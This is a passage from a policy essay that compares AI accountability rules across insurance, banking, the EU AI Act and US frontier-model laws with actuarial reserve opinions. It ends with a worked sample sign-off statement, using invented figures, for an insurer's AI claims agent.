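The NAIC's instructions for reserve opinions specify who signs, by what date and in what form. Its model bulletin on AI, issued in December 2023, is much less demanding and does not ask any individual to sign. In it, the NAIC asks insurers to have a written programme for governing AI that covers testing, data and contracts with suppliers. Senior management should be responsible for the programme and answer to the board. Regulators can request the documents when they investigate or examine an insurer. The bulletin takes effect only in states that adopt it, and many have.

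An American insurer could therefore need a named actuary to vouch for its reserves while nobody signs off on the AI system that decides which claims to pay.

A 2021 Colorado law bars insurers from using outside data about consumers, such as credit records or shopping habits, or algorithms that rely on it, in ways that result in unfair discrimination by race, sex or certain other characteristics. One or more officers of the insurer must attest that it has properly maintained a system for managing this risk. Under the regulation that followed, life insurers must report to the state every year. An officer signs the report to confirm compliance, and an insurer that can't confirm it must submit a plan to correct the problem. The state has since extended the regulation to car and health insurers.

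The officer's statement is the closest American equivalent to a reserve opinion among these rules. It goes to a regulator every year, and an officer who cannot honestly sign has an alternative. But the officer signs for the insurer's compliance, does not have to judge whether a given algorithm is fair, and needs no particular qualification. The officer could sign truthfully even if the insurer's thorough procedure had missed a discriminatory algorithm.

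Banks have a longer tradition of checking models. From 2011 their regulators relied on SR 11-7, guidance that asked banks to test models before use, monitor them, and subject them to "effective challenge" from informed people with enough independence and influence to force changes. SR 26-2 replaced it in 2026. The new guidance also lacks the force of law and works through the bank's own governance, and nobody has to sign a public or regulatory opinion on a model. AI sign-off could usefully borrow the independent challenger, which the British and Colorado rules do not require for AI.

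### The European Union

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, has the most detailed duties on human oversight. They apply to uses the Act classes as high-risk, including hiring, credit scoring, and setting prices or assessing risk for individuals' life and health insurance. Car and home insurance are not included. The duties were due to begin in August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027.

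The Act separates the provider, which develops a system, from the deployer, which uses it. An insurer that builds and uses its own pricing model is both. Providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them, including by understanding their limits, overriding them and stopping them. The overseers should also be aware that people tend to rely too much on such systems. Deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

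The Act does not make the human overseer answer for the outcome, and fines fall on the provider or deployer. An insurer could give the role to a junior employee who has formal authority to stop the pricing model but could not realistically use it. The legal duty would remain with the company, although Elish's concept of the moral crumple zone suggests that the employee might get the blame internally.

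The EU AI Act requires a signed declaration for each high-risk system. In it, the provider states that the system meets the Act's requirements and gives the name and function of the person who signed on the company's behalf. For most high-risk uses, including insurance pricing, the provider assesses the system itself, with no outside reviewer. The declaration covers only one system, so it is narrower than a British senior manager's responsibility. The signature commits the company and puts no professional licence at risk.

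### Developers of frontier models

Three American states have laws for companies that develop the most advanced AI models, but none of these laws requires an individual to sign a statement that a model is safe to release.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow a framework describing how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. They must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. The law also protects employees who raise concerns about serious dangers. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has similar requirements, with a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents.

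Illinois's SB 315 adds annual independent audits of large developers from 2028, giving it an outside check that the other two lack. The audits could also support a signed release statement limited to the developer's tests and their results, but a developer may release several models between audits.

These laws rely heavily on the company's own framework, so a developer that sets itself demanding limits can more easily break them than one that sets vague limits. Actuaries have similar freedom in setting their ranges, but they work within rules that a professional body writes.

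### Scored against the actuarial model

The table scores each set of rules against the parts of an American reserve opinion. "Partly" means the rules contain a weaker version of the part, or apply it only to some of the firms they cover. The scores are judgements, and another reader could score some of them one step higher or lower.

| Working part | UK Senior Managers Regime | NAIC bulletin | Colorado insurance rules | US bank guidance | EU AI Act | State frontier laws |
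|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who answers | A named executive, and the firm | The firm | The firm, with an officer's signature | The firm | The firm, with a signature on its behalf | The firm |
| Named person | Yes | No | Yes | No | Partly | No |
| Narrow question | No | No | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Written standard | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Qualification | Partly | No | No | Partly | Partly | No |
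| Access to data | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Independence | No | No | No | Partly | No | Partly, in Illinois from 2028 |
| Regulator who reads the result | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Protected exit | Partly | No | No | No | Partly | Partly, in California |
| Sanction on the person | Yes | No | No | No | No | No |

Most parts of actuarial sign-off exist somewhere, but no single set of rules combines them. Britain has a named person who can be personally sanctioned, Colorado has an annual statement that a regulator reads, and banks have an independent challenger.

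The British column shows why naming a responsible person is not enough. An executive can lose their career over an AI system, which is a stronger threat than most actuaries face. But the executive answers for a whole area of the business, under a standard that lawyers find unclear, and never has to state what they believe about the system. After a failure, the regulator has to reconstruct what the executive knew from emails and committee papers, whereas an actuary's opinion and report already contain most of what the actuary knew.

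Qualification would take the longest to add. Regulators check that a British senior manager is fit for the post, and the EU requires overseers to be competent, but neither regime includes an examination or a period of supervised practice for judging AI systems. The narrow question and the written standard would be quicker to add, because a regulator, or even a single firm, could introduce them for one use of AI without waiting for a new profession.

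### A statement for one claims agent

The Senior Managers Regime is the easiest of these rules to build on, because the person and the penalty are already there. Suppose a British home insurer lets an AI agent decide 200,000 claims a year at Mills's observer level. The law doesn't require its head of claims to sign anything about the agent. If it did, a useful statement might read as follows, with invented figures:

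> I am the senior manager responsible for household claims. This statement covers version 4 of the claims agent, which decides claims of up to £5,000 without a person reviewing them. It is valid for six months or until the supplier or the company changes the agent, whichever is sooner. Before launch, the board set a limit of one wrong decision in 100. A decision is wrong if an experienced claims handler with the same evidence and policy wording would have decided differently by more than £100. Our handlers' error rate in the previous year was 1.5%. Internal audit, which does not report to me, chose 3,000 of the agent's decisions at random. Handlers reviewed them without seeing the agent's reasons and found 12 wrong. Internal audit had also planted 50 wrong decisions among the files, and the handlers caught 45. In my opinion the agent's error rate is within the board's limit. This opinion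 does not cover customers we had recorded as vulnerable, because four of 300 decisions about them were wrong, which is above the limit. It also does not cover flood claims, because the test included only 40, too few to support a conclusion. A person now decides all claims in both groups. I relied on the supplier's information about how it trained the model and did not check it. There is a significant risk that the error rate will exceed the limit after a major storm, because the agent has not handled one. The head of internal audit proposed a limit of 0.5%. I disagreed, and we both explained our reasons to the board.

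Twelve errors in 3,000 decisions is a rate of 0.4%, but allowing for chance, the true rate could be as high as about 0.65%. The handlers missed five of the 50 planted errors, so they probably missed some real ones too. Their true catch rate could be as low as about 80%, which would raise the upper figure to about 0.8%. This is below the board's limit of 1% but above the 0.5% that the head of internal audit wanted. At 0.8%, the agent would make 1,600 wrong decisions a year.

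Each paragraph is modeled on the reserve opinion. The first narrows the question, and the second records the standard before anyone knows the results. The fourth resembles a qualified opinion, and the fifth combines a reliance disclosure with a warning. The last applies the rule that insurers report disagreements with a departing actuary, but does so before anybody has left.

The statement still has two weaknesses. The head of claims wants the agent to succeed because it makes the department cheaper to run, so internal audit's role matters more than the signature. The signer also doesn't have to be qualified in testing AI, so a manager who did not understand the sampling could copy last year's wording. A second statement from the specialist who carried out the tests would help with both problems.

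Managers might resist signing, because a regulator could use a written opinion against them. But the opinion would also protect careful managers. In Addleshaw Goddard's case, a manager with a 1% limit and a properly sampled trial would probably have discovered the 5% of customers whom the tool harmed, and so could not have signed. If the harm appeared only later, the manager could show what the tests had found and why approval had seemed reasonable.

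It would also be simpler to enforce. If the supplier updated the model in March and the head of claims kept using it until September without a new test or statement, the FCA could establish the breach from those two dates. It would not have to prove that the agent's decisions were wrong or that the manager should have understood how the agent worked.
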